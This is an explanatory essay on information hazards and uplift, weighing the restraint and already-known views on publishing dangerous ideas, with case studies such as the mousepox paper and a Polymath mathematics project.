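# Information hazards and the open discussion of dangerous ideas

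## What an information hazard is and what counts as helping an attacker

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The standard examples are the genetic sequence of a deadly virus and the blueprint of a nuclear weapon, but the term also covers much smaller things, such as a note from which a burglar could learn when a family will be away. Biologists face the problem when they decide whether to publish a worrying experiment, and software researchers face it when they find a flaw in a program that millions of people use. Anyone who cannot warn the public of a danger without describing it faces the same problem. The practical questions are when open discussion of a dangerous idea helps people who would misuse it, and how that help compares with the benefits of openness.

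The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this definition in *Information Hazards* (2011) and sorted the ways knowledge can hurt people into more than thirty types. He limited the term to true information. A false report that a poisonous medicine is safe can kill, but he left such cases out because he thought many of them obvious. Because the definition requires only a risk of harm, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe, as the research group Convergence Analysis points out in a guide to the concept. When people have no specific reason to expect harm and just want to keep the possibility in mind, the group prefers the term "potential information hazard", since otherwise all of biology would count as an information hazard.

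Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it. Bostrom catalogued harms, but said he was not asking how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of information. He thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard. He ended the paper by sketching two opposed policies, being more selective about which fields of knowledge to promote and remaining committed to free inquiry, and did not choose between them. In practice, people often use the term more bluntly. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing on biological risk for the effective altruism community, complain that calling something an "info hazard" ends discussion without argument, because the person who does so can decline to give reasons by saying that the reasons are hazardous too.

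Bostrom's list also includes information that harms only the person who learns it, such as the ending of a film, but disputes over publication concern harm to other people.

### Data, ideas and attention

One of Bostrom's examples is a burglar, who is more likely to succeed if he knows where the household keeps its money and when the owners will be home. Such details are data hazards, which are specific facts that create a risk when they spread. Other examples are an alarm code and the hiding place of a spare key.

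An idea can be hazardous without such details. Suppose someone points out that people who post holiday photographs reveal that their homes are empty. The remark contains no address or date, but a burglar who had never thought of it can now find both. Bostrom's more serious example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Merely demonstrating that something is possible can have the same effect, because it shows imitators that their effort will not be wasted. Ideas and data differ in degree, and much of the argument about what to publish is about where a text falls between the two.

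An attention hazard can arise from facts that anyone could already look up. Imagine that a town keeps the building plans of all its ten thousand houses in a public archive. The archive is of little use to a burglar, because he cannot study ten thousand plans. If a newspaper then reports that the plans of one house show a cellar door hidden from the street, he no longer has to search, even though the plans were already public. Bostrom argues similarly that an adversary has to find the promising options among countless ways to do harm, so the more defenders focus their discussion on their worst weaknesses, the more useful that discussion may be to him.

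Repeating public information can therefore be harmful, but the existence of attention hazards doesn't mean it always is. How much a pointer helps an attacker depends on how much searching the attacker still had to do. If every burglar in town already talks about the cellar door, the article adds nothing. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

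### Uplift

Uplift is how much more likely or more harmful an attack is when the attacker has received some information than it would have been without that information. It is easy to misjudge because only one of the two situations ever takes place.

Suppose a homeowner keeps a spare key under a flowerpot, and a neighbour mentions this on a public web page. The information is dangerous because anyone who has it can open the door. Whether the neighbour's message adds danger is a separate question. A practised burglar looks under the flowerpot at every house he tries. If he would get in nine times out of ten with or without the message, his uplift is zero. If the message raises a beginner's chance of getting in from one in ten to nine in ten, the beginner's uplift is eighty percentage points.

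Information that looks innocent can also help an attacker. A burglar who already has the key may need to know only that the family dines out on Saturdays. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) generalizes this point. It counts information as high-risk only if it gives a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. It adds that when an attack needs several pieces of knowledge, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous to share.

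The estimate of uplift then depends on what "without the disclosure" means. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use the phrase "counterfactual possession" for the case in which the attacker would have acquired the knowledge anyway, by working it out himself, hearing it from another attacker, or reading it in somebody else's publication. They would exclude that last route when deciding whether to publish. If every researcher reasons that a rival will soon publish the same result, each can call their own contribution harmless while the field as a whole gives attackers the knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Whether to count that route is more a choice about how to assign responsibility than a question of fact, so two people who agree on all the facts can reach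 different estimates of uplift.

Experimenters can sometimes compare how people perform with and without a particular kind of help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time. For eight weeks, the participants worked on laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Someone who had watched only the AI group might easily have credited the models for the four successes. However, so few people finished that the trial could not rule out even a doubling of the success rate, and it tested only models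 from mid-2025.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, similarly define harmful uplift as the increase in a person's ability to do harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They propose measuring it by dividing performance with the AI by performance without it, so that 1 means no help and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If the person could have done nothing unaided, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that an incapable person has become capable. A ratio makes studies easier to compare but hides the size of the increase. A burglar whose chances of success rise from one in a thousand to five in a thousand has the same ratio as one whose chances rise from one in ten to five in ten, though the second burglar's chances rise by a hundred times as much.

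Organizations also differ in what they mean by "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research institute RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks. OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means the improvement of one model version over another.

### Who receives the information

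Uplift depends on what the recipient could already do, so the same page can be worthless to one reader and valuable to another. Lewis and colleagues note that even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is practically useful only to a state or something like one, whereas a single person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the people who gain most as being in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it themselves.

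The literature usually separates states, organised groups and lone attackers. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, apply this division to help from AI systems. A lone attacker gains information and troubleshooting advice but still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to turn the same information into an operation. States may gain the least proportionally because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms for a state with specialists and advanced laboratories. Chan and colleagues add the insider, a person whose legitimate access lets them bypass the checks that stop everyone else.

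All of these are bad actors if they mean to do harm. A careless actor does not mean to do harm but may cause it by acting on what they have read. Crawford and colleagues give the example of rabbit haemorrhagic disease, which began to spread in New Zealand in 1997. Australia used the virus to control rabbits, and the authorities believe that farmers smuggled it into New Zealand and released it after the government had refused to allow its use. Official definitions also cover careless actors. The survey of life scientists in *Unmet Expectations* follows a World Health Organization framework and counts as a "dual-use information risk" any publication that makes it easier to cause harm, either by deliberately misusing biological agents or by accident.

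### Dual use, tacit knowledge and the offence-defence balance

Something is dual-use if it can serve both good and bad ends. Both locksmiths and burglars can learn from a locksmith's manual. Lewis and colleagues argue that dual use is so common in biology that no clear line separates dangerous findings from safe ones. For example, an account of how an ordinary drug works could help someone make a microbe that resists it, and an alarming result may turn out to be useful because it warned people of a danger.

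Written instructions alone don't give people the skill to carry them out, however. Some of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and can hardly write down. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the concept, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis gives an example in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. When the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory in 1952, its designers had access to everything the first had written down, but their first two tests still failed, probably in part because they were also trying new designs. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it slower, costlier and more prone to early failure. Technology can also reduce the need for tacit knowledge. A now routine method of copying DNA once depended on the one technician in each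 laboratory with "golden hands", until manufacturers built the skill into a machine.

Information that helps attackers can also help defenders. In the study of war, the offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) calls it central to understanding how new technologies affect international security. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the idea to knowledge, where it means how much a piece of information helps attackers relative to defenders. If the owner of the house reads the neighbour's message about the flowerpot, he can move the key within a minute, and the disclosure may leave him safer. A message about a weakness in every lock in town helps burglars, who can use it that night, more than owners, who need months and money to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse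 and effects on security, leaving out accidents and the wider benefits of open science.

People who accept these terms still disagree about what to do with a dangerous idea. Supporters of the restraint view would not develop such ideas in public, because they think public discussion works out the details for attackers. The already-known view is that publication adds little, because determined actors have the knowledge or can get it. Supporters of the openness view think public discussion usually does more to protect people than to endanger them, because defenders cannot prepare for what they have not heard of. Lewis and colleagues hold the controlled-sharing view, that the main choice is what to tell whom, when and in what detail.

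## The case for restraint: public discussion works the idea out

Supporters of restraint can accept that openness has benefits. They argue that people who discuss a dangerous idea in public do part of an attacker's work, often better than he could. An attacker has to choose among a huge number of possible methods, and discussion points to the ones likely to work. He may be able to carry out a plan he would never have thought of. Once the plan is public, nobody can take it back, and other readers correct its errors and fill its gaps.

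### Choosing among methods

Defenders make the attacker's search easier even when they discuss a danger only in general terms. If experts talk mostly about defending against viruses, Bostrom argues, an adversary may conclude that viral weapons are more promising than explosives or chemicals. He sees a similar problem in military research, where a country that develops a new weapon may face that weapon in the next war if the design leaks. He suggests that the United States might hold back from developing electromagnetic pulse weapons because it relies on electronics more heavily than its adversaries do.

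Defenders may also produce most of the dangerous ideas. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish think biosecurity researchers probably far outnumber people interested in bioterrorism, and are often better educated or more creative. Researchers may also look for threats on purpose, which would make their ideas more likely to be dangerous. Crawford and colleagues give no figures for these claims, though the difference in numbers is easy to believe. Professional incentives then encourage researchers to publish. Lewis and colleagues note that funders increasingly require biologists to make their data public, and that universities seldom grant tenure for papers a researcher has withheld.

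Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) apply the same worry to reading groups in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, which they wrote for people new to the field. They point out that many professionals in pandemic preparedness don't focus on the most extreme catastrophes, so well-meaning discussion groups could end up doing the vast majority of the brainstorming about how such a catastrophe might happen.

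Science fiction writers also invent attacks and write about them. A commenter on the post by Crawford and colleagues noted that those who write about the near future often have scientific training and describe attacks clearly, though without the technical details. The commenter suspected that a good story might inspire a poorly educated attacker more than a technical discussion would. If so, researchers' silence would remove only some of the suggestions an attacker might come across.

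### Attackers who can follow a plan but not invent one

Discussing dangerous ideas in public matters more if attackers have few ideas of their own, and Davis Kingsley argued in 2018 that this is the case. In his view, attackers are fairly good at carrying out existing plans but poor at thinking of new ones. He argues that a method may be available for decades, with no relevant change in technology, before one prominent case leads many people to use it. He gives vehicle attacks on crowds and the 1982 Tylenol poisonings as examples, and infers that attackers had lacked the idea.

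He also warns analytical people not to assume that everyone else has had the thoughts that seem obvious to them. A white paper may describe a method publicly while only a few people know of it.

Research on terrorism supports part of this. *Terrorist Innovation* (Dolnik, 2016) finds that terrorists mostly emulate and adapt, using technologies that are never completely new and improving them in small steps. *Violent Extremist Innovation* (2021), a report from ICSR, a research centre on radicalisation, describes terrorists as constantly innovating. The two findings are compatible, because Dolnik counts any improvement of an existing capability as innovation. But they make Kingsley's attackers look somewhat more able. People who are good at adapting borrowed methods could do a lot with a bare suggestion, so leaving out the details might not stop them.

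Groups may also stick to old methods for reasons other than a lack of imagination. An introduction to Moghadam's *Drivers of Terrorist Innovation* explains that many groups use the same few tactics because they don't want to risk failure. ICSR found that salafi-jihadi groups innovate more than racially and ethnically motivated extremists, and attributes this mostly to the ungoverned territory where the former can train and experiment. Experts at a 2010 workshop sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency concluded that innovation is constant in terrorism but that little is known about how it happens. Kingsley's generalization is plausible, but it rests on a few striking cases.

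It also may not hold for every attacker. Lewis and colleagues would share easily discovered hazards widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, since such attackers probably know them already or will find them. If the likely attackers are numerous and unsophisticated, publishing even an easy insight can be risky, because many of them would never have found it alone. Kingsley's argument is therefore strongest for simple methods that many people could carry out.

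### How readers develop an idea

Crawford and colleagues illustrate the next step with an invented disease. One researcher publishes a report on weaknesses in a country's water supply and names an agent that could exploit them, but deliberately leaves out the methods. A second researcher, who also wants to prevent harm, then writes a paper that supplies the genetic sequence and the laboratory procedures. The first researcher's caution achieves little, because the report gave someone else a reason to supply the missing details.

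Mathematicians have gone through a harmless version of this process in public. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that there are infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes no more than 70,000,000 apart. He noted in his paper that this figure was not the best possible and left the improvement to others. Within a week or so, somebody pointed out on a website that replacing one crude estimate would lower it to 63,374,611. Dozens of small improvements followed, and the contributors organized themselves into a Polymath project, in which mathematicians work on a problem together in public. They brought the figure down to 4,680 in about three months, according to the participants' retrospective, *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014).

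The details resemble what the restraint view predicts. Readers quickly pointed out errors in the posts. Someone noticed that an earlier paper had already solved a problem the group had just worked through. Specialists who had not been involved at first contributed better methods. The participants split the problem into five parts, and each group passed its improvements to the next. Terence Tao, one of the leading contributors, had intended to go back to his own research but kept returning because ten minutes' work might briefly earn him the "world record". An unfinished idea can evidently attract able people who had no plans to work on it.

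This project was unusually successful, however. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021) counts 15 projects after the first one, six of which led to a peer-reviewed paper, and some of the others stalled after promising starts. Even in the prime number project, the next big advance came from an outsider, James Maynard, who found a simpler argument that reduced the figure to 600. The group then worked with him to reach 246. Mathematics also suits this kind of collaboration better than most subjects, since a reader can check a step without a laboratory. The case is good evidence that a crowd can rapidly improve a well-specified idea, but weaker evidence that it can turn a vague danger into a working plan.

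### A toy model

A toy model shows why supporters of restraint put so much weight on numbers. Suppose that an idea becomes usable once people have solved *k* steps, one after another. Each of *n* people solves steps at an average rate of *r* a year, and whoever solves a step tells the others. Together they solve *nr* steps a year, so the expected time to finish is

*k* / (*nr*) years.

If the idea takes four steps to work out, five weak attackers who each complete 0.02 steps a year need 4 / (5 × 0.02) = 40 years on average. Two hundred capable people who discuss it in public and each complete 0.1 steps a year need 4 / (200 × 0.1) = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The public group is 200 times as fast because its members are each five times as fast and there are forty times as many of them.

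The attackers benefit even if the discussion stops early. If the public group solves two steps and then stops, the attackers' expected time drops from 40 years to 20.

The economist Michael Kremer used a similar assumption on a much larger scale in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on population size, so a larger population produces proportionally more inventions. He found that among societies with no technological contact, those that started with more people had faster technological change. This supports a general link between the number of people and the number of ideas, but the evidence comes from whole societies over thousands of years, which is very different from an online discussion lasting ten weeks.

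In the model, the two-hundredth person adds as much as the first. In practice people duplicate each other's work, which Collins calls "stepping on toes" in *More people, more ideas*. Contributions are also uneven. According to *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012), a small fraction of the participants in the first Polymath project wrote most of the content, although almost everyone contributed something influential. If a group's speed grows only with the square root of its size, the public group needs about 2.8 years and the attackers about 89. The gap shrinks from a factor of 200 to about 32, so the conclusion holds even with quite strong diminishing returns.

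The model also assumes that discussion can solve every step, which is a more serious weakness. Suppose the fourth step requires laboratory skill that the attackers must acquire on their own at their old rate. Discussion then solves the other three steps in about eight weeks, but the fourth still takes the attackers ten years on average, and could take much longer if it is harder than the others. The model therefore fits software flaws and simple plans better than it fits weapons that depend on tacit knowledge.

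The model also leaves out defenders, who can read the same discussion and may use the ten weeks to prepare. Bakerlee and Alexanian expect them to gain less than one might hope in biology, because a specific biological weakness is often vastly harder to fix than a software flaw, which programmers can usually patch. They also argue that the most useful defences, such as cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and quickly adaptable vaccines, would often be the same whatever the threat. If they are right, a detailed description of one threat helps an attacker more than it changes what defenders do. The calculation also does not cover attackers who already know the idea, for whom the 40 years have passed.

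### No way to take it back

Someone who keeps an idea private can still publish it later, but publication cannot be undone. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, warns that a single well-meaning scientist is enough to release a hazard irretrievably. He also thinks that each new citation of a hazard that is already public makes the dangerous details easier to find, and he deliberately left citations out of his own paragraph on such hazards.

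The number of people who know a dangerous idea also matters, because one person is enough to spread it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when more people are each able to release something harmful, it is more likely that at least one of them will wrongly judge it beneficial, even if they all mean well. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that even if twenty-four people each discover a hazard and keep quiet, a twenty-fifth can still spread it.

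Bakerlee and Alexanian argue that delaying disclosure has value even if somebody will eventually talk. In their example, a new weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and it will become widely known in ten years if nobody discloses it now. Disclosing it today lengthens exposure from 20 years to 30. If the risk grows in proportion to exposure, the design's contribution rises by half, from 5% of the original total to 7.5%.

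They describe the difference as 2.5 percentage points of added risk, which they call "a lot". That is misleading if 5% is the design's share of the total risk. If the total risk of a catastrophe were 10%, disclosure would raise it to 10.25%, a tenth of the increase they give. That would still be a serious increase for one conversation to cause. The example also leaves out anything defenders could do with ten years' warning. Silence can also do irreversible harm, if an attack comes before the people who could have prevented it hear of the danger.

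Their version of restraint allows a good deal of discussion. They advise beginners to use well-known historical cases, such as smallpox and the 1918 influenza pandemic, rather than invent new ways of causing harm. A group can also discuss an imaginary respiratory virus that kills 99% of the people it infects, as long as nobody speculates about how its biology would work. They accept that it is sometimes right to disclose a specific threat to the few people who could develop countermeasures. They defend this caution even though they agree that norms against exploring ideas are "awful" for people's ability to think a problem through.

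### Suggesting, improving and demonstrating

People who say that discussion "gives attackers ideas" may mean that it suggests an idea, improves one, or shows that one can be carried out. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

To show that public discussion gives attackers ideas, one would need evidence that an attacker had not considered a method, encountered it in public discussion, and then adopted it. Timing is not enough, since the attacker might have learned of the method elsewhere or had another reason to change tactics. Private records are much stronger evidence. Bakerlee and Alexanian cite a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. This is direct evidence that discussion suggested the idea, but it does not show that a successful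 attack became more likely as a result.

Discussion can improve a dangerous idea even if every attacker already knows the basic version. To support this claim, one would compare the plan before and after the discussion, then show that a likely attacker could use the improvements. The prime number project is evidence that discussion can improve ideas in mathematics. For a dangerous plan, it would not be enough to show an improvement that only an expert could apply.

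A demonstration matters most to someone who knows of a method but doubts that it will work. Confirming this effect would require evidence that doubt had held attackers back and that the demonstration removed it. The most likely examples are groups that avoid new tactics because they fear failure. Ordinary discussion does little to remove such doubt, because speculating about a method doesn't prove that it works, whereas a successful experiment or attack does.

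Researchers assembled the horsepox virus, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA that they had bought commercially. They said one benefit of the work was showing that such a synthesis was possible. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency* rejects this justification because it would allow people to create a new pandemic risk merely to show that the risk exists. According to Esvelt, specialists in synthetic biology already knew that such viruses could be made, since others had assembled far larger genomes. In his view, the news coverage spelled out the possibilities for people who would not have made the connection themselves.

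### The dispute over *What We Owe the Future*

A short online exchange about *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, concerned the difference between suggesting an idea and improving one. The book, published in 2022 with a large publicity campaign, argued that people should do much more to protect future generations, and named man-made pandemics among the dangers that could end humanity. It acknowledged that raising awareness of biological weapons could lead malicious people to try to develop them. When MacAskill took questions from readers, one objected that discussing these weapons in a book for a general audience was a bad decision and would, on balance, make a biological catastrophe more likely. The reader asked whether MacAskill had discussed the risk with biosecurity experts.

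MacAskill answered that he and his team had taken extensive advice, including from people who knew the field and had thought hard about how to communicate such ideas in public. He wrote that they had been careful to mention only ideas already under public discussion.

MacAskill's answer deals well with the worry that the book might improve an attacker's plan, since the book added no new information. It only partly answers the reader's objection, which was about awareness. Most people who would buy a popular book may not know a fact that is already public, so the book could still have created an attention hazard. The expert advice may have covered this point too, but MacAskill did not say what the advisers thought.

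The reader's case was also incomplete. The reader neither estimated how many dangerous people the book would alert nor weighed that against the protective work it might encourage, and both steps are needed to conclude that the book made a catastrophe more likely on balance. If the people capable of building such a weapon had known about the possibility for years, a popular book could add very little to the danger.

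## The reply that determined actors already know

MacAskill's assurance that his book mentioned only ideas already under public discussion is one use of a more general argument, the already-known view. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An idea is dangerous only in the hands of people who are able to carry it out.
2. Anyone able to carry it out is also able to find it.
3. Anyone who is able to find it, and wants to do harm, will find it.
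4. Publishing the idea therefore makes no difference to the people who matter.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and if true, it would mean that discussing an idea gives attackers no uplift, however frightening the idea sounds. Premise 1 is close to true, though it leaves out people who cannot use an idea but pass it on to someone who can. Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims that hold only for some ideas and some attackers. People who use the argument rarely state its assumption that anyone able to find an idea will find it, though a capable person may never look.

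### Support for the argument

Around the time of the Great Exhibition of 1851, A. C. Hobbs exposed weaknesses in some of the best English locks, and many people thought it wrong to discuss them openly. Hobbs and Dodd replied in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". They recalled that timid people had once feared that describing how milk was adulterated would teach the practice. According to Hobbs and Dodd, milkmen already knew how to do it, and only their customers learned anything from the description.

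Milk is close to an ideal case for the argument, because milkmen had the best opportunity to adulterate it and could learn how in the course of their trade. Locks are a less clear case. A note in the 1868 edition records that Hobbs had needed sixteen days to pick a lock made by the firm of Bramah. A Mr Smyth, defending the firm's locks, reported that another man had kept one for twelve months, worked on it in the evenings and failed to open it. If that is right, discussing the lock's defects may well have done little harm, but only because hardly any thief could have used the information. This would not show that thieves already had it.

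Modern biology further supports the argument because so much of the field is public. In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a US National Academies committee of experts counted well over 10,000 life-science journals worldwide. It noted that even high school students routinely did recombinant DNA experiments, and that anyone could easily find information about genetic engineering on the internet. The committee thought it unrealistic to keep such knowledge within a few countries. But it was describing the field as a whole, and a particular result can still be new or hard to find.

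Security engineers go further and plan as if the attacker knew everything about a system. Kerckhoffs's principle, which the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in the nineteenth century, is that a cipher system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". A former official told the computer security researcher Steven Bellovin that one American security centre assumed the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

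This is good advice for designers, but it doesn't show that publication is harmless. A cautious designer assumes that attackers know the design, whether or not they do. The principle also works because the only secret is a key, which the owner can replace after a leak. Publishing the design of such a system does little harm, but much of what people want to protect isn't built this way. The human immune system, for example, has no key to replace, so its weaknesses remain after they are published.

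Lewis and colleagues accept that "security by obscurity" may be unreliable, but they think a public row over whether somebody should have released a finding may be even worse, because it shows attackers which methods experts fear most.

Another version of the argument is that attackers have other options even if they don't know the idea in question. The blog Emptywheel argues that determined terrorists can already choose from many fully described weapons, however much scientific information governments keep secret. Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, similarly thinks it is difficult to make the situation worse because the genomes of pandemic influenza viruses are public.

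Attackers who already know many methods would gain nothing from a new one only if it were no better than the old ones. An attacker who knows ten methods still gains from an eleventh if it is easier, more destructive or harder to defend against. Gregory Lewis, first author of Lewis et al., told Turchin that he found it unfathomable to be confident enough in this kind of saturation to base a strategy on it.

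### Who can find the idea and who can use it

Whether people would find an idea and whether they could use it are separate questions, and the answers can come in any combination.

| | Could use the idea | Could not use the idea |
|---|---|---|
| **Would find it alone** | Publication adds little, beyond perhaps saving time. Example: a state weapons laboratory. | Publication adds nothing. Example: a theorist with no practical skill. |
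| **Would not find it alone** | Publication supplies the missing piece. Example: someone with ordinary means who has never thought of a simple method. | Publication adds nothing for now. Example: a casual reader with no training or equipment. |

The argument holds in three of the four cells. It fails for people who could use the idea but would not have found it themselves, so its strength depends largely on how many such people there are.

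The claim that anyone able to use a dangerous idea could also find it is most reliable for ideas that are hard to use. Building a nuclear weapon takes so much knowledge that anyone equipped to do it will have come across the basic idea long before. But a great many people could carry out a simple method that needs no training, and most of them may never have thought of it.

This is why Lewis and colleagues would share easily found information more freely when adversaries are few and sophisticated than when they are many and unsophisticated. Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose that *N* people or groups want to do harm, that a share *u* of them could use a certain idea, and that a share *f* of those would find it alone. If they all read the publication, the number who gain a method they could use is

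*N* × *u* × (1 − *f*).

If five sophisticated groups could all use an idea and each had a 95% chance of finding it alone, publication would give it to 5 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.25 new groups on average. If only a tenth of 1,000 unsophisticated people could use the idea, and 90% of those would find it alone, publication would give it to 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 new people. That is forty times as many, even though the unsophisticated people who could use the idea are almost as likely to find it alone.

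The formula counts attackers rather than harm, so one sophisticated group could still matter more than ten amateurs. Both shares are also hard to estimate, though trials of novices provide some evidence about *u* and rates of rediscovery provide some about *f*. Even 95% may be too high for sophisticated adversaries, since Lewis and colleagues report that Japan took up biological weapons after the Western powers publicly repudiated them, which suggested that they were useful.

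People's ability to use dangerous information can also change. Lewis and colleagues point out that information becomes more hazardous if it relies on a technique that is about to get much cheaper. A reader who can do nothing with a paper this year may be able to use it in ten years, and the paper will still be available then.

An author's inability to carry out an idea is also little comfort. Lewis and colleagues note that people with neither the ability nor the wish to misuse a hazard can still create one. Such a person is harmless while the idea stays private, but publication brings it to people who have the means to carry it out and had not thought of it.

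### Available, noticed and usable

People who say that an idea is "already out there" usually mean that someone who knew what to look for could find it. To use it, an attacker must also recognize it as a way to get what he wants, and have the skill, money and materials to carry it out. One citation proves that an idea is available, but it is weak evidence that any attacker has recognized its use or could carry it out.

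The volume of publication makes biological knowledge available, but it also makes any single item easy to miss. The National Academies put the number of peer-reviewed biomedical articles at 491,620 for 2001 alone, or about 1,350 a day. Even an attacker with access to all of them would read only a tiny fraction.

Turchin argues that discussing what is already public knowledge is not a hazard. He gives other reasons not to worry too much. If an outsider thought of an idea in a single day, specialists probably find it obvious. A layman using Wikipedia is unlikely to think of anything really powerful that a hostile state's secret service could not. Some ideas will also come out soon anyway, from people who care less about preventing harm. But Turchin would discuss risks openly only in general terms and withhold dangerous technical details.

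Turchin's claim about public knowledge conflicts with Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard. Bostrom adds that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one sign of how much could be gained from it.

Turchin and Bostrom disagree less than this suggests. Turchin's example of public knowledge is the risk from AI, which people already discuss widely. He accepts that attention can be hazardous but thinks the hazard is smaller when a topic is already prominent, which is hard to dispute. They disagree mainly about facts that are public but obscure, such as a finding in a specialist journal that no newspaper has reported.

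Turchin's practical advice works badly for such facts. He recommends that people with a worrying idea search the internet for it, and expects they will usually find it already published. But a search can only show that the idea is available. He then recommends asking a respected scientist in private, which is sensible, but Kingsley's charge that analytical people assume everyone else thinks as they do also applies to that scientist. An immunologist can say whether an idea is obvious to immunologists. Lewis's reply to Turchin proposed the stricter test of whether the idea would be new to a relatively uninformed bad actor. By that standard, people should avoid highlighting dangerous material buried in the scientific literature.

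Kingsley relied on the already-known argument when he published his warning. One of his examples was using vehicles to attack crowds, and a reader who had not heard of the tactic worried that the post might spread it. Kingsley replied that he had considered this for some time and decided that terrorist organizations already knew of the method and the media were discussing it widely, so comparatively few dangerous people would hear of it from him first. This argument is much better than pointing to an old publication, because it is about what likely attackers have noticed.

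### Mousepox

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had modified unexpectedly killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not make people ill, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that someone could use the finding to make a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus. *Dual-use decision making* (2015) treats the case as the moment when policymakers became aware of the dual-use dilemma in biology.

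Before publishing, the researchers consulted colleagues and two smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the results, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. The head of their research organization also contacted the Australian government, which did not object because it found no violation of the treaty banning biological weapons. Ronald Jackson, one of the lead researchers, later pointed out that four earlier papers had described related effects in another poxvirus.

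BioCentury's *Mouse contraceptives gone bad* (2001) presented the finding as unsurprising to anyone with a scientific knowledge of immunology. Two scientists at the same Australian institution, Müllbacher and Lobigs, also thought the result predictable. But while others used its predictability to defend the paper, Lewis and colleagues report that these two concluded the team should never have attempted the work.

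Specialists had foreseen that the experiment might create a lethal virus, but they did not expect it to. This is a weaker claim than either side made, and the planning records support it. Before the work began, the researchers told the committees reviewing it that the virus might kill the mice, but they thought this unlikely because earlier test mice had been genetically resistant. Jackson says that neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment. The experiment showed that the idea worked, at least in mice, and this could matter even to a reader who had already thought of it.

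If a result was predictable, we should expect its publication to help the most capable readers less. Ken Alibek, a former leader of the Soviet biological weapons programme, commented that one engineered microbe or another could overcome any vaccine. People with his background did not need a paper about mice for the general idea. But the specialists who called the result predictable were relying on their own knowledge, so their judgement does not show that attackers without their training could have predicted it.

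The Australian government's main reason for favouring publication is also hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone already knew. According to Lewis and colleagues, officials worried that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing how dangerous the result could be. Such a warning is useful only if some working scientists had not thought of the danger. Attackers could still have known about it when careless scientists did not, since attackers look for dangers on purpose, but that claim needs its own evidence.

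Later research suggests that even specialists learned something from the paper, since a result that added nothing would probably not have changed what they worked on. Lewis and colleagues note that it prompted efforts to develop drugs against smallpox, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough. In 2003 Mark Buller, a virologist at Saint Louis University with US federal funding, presented another altered mousepox strain that killed vaccinated mice. The Los Angeles Times' *Creation of a Deadly Virus Sets Off Furor* (2003) reported that this revived fears that research would produce knowledge useful to bioterrorists.

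Even if the result was predictable and the paper taught immunologists nothing, that would not justify the publicity, which reached many people who did not read virology journals. Jackson's colleague Ian Ramshaw mentioned the forthcoming paper to *New Scientist* during an interview about something else, and the magazine prepared an article to coincide with publication. Jackson thought the article sensationalized the link to biological weapons. The Federation of American Scientists describes tremendous media attention, which increased again after the anthrax letters that October. A spokesman for Porton Down, the British biodefence laboratory, said that making scientists aware of what their discoveries could do inevitably risked alerting "the unscrupulous" as well.

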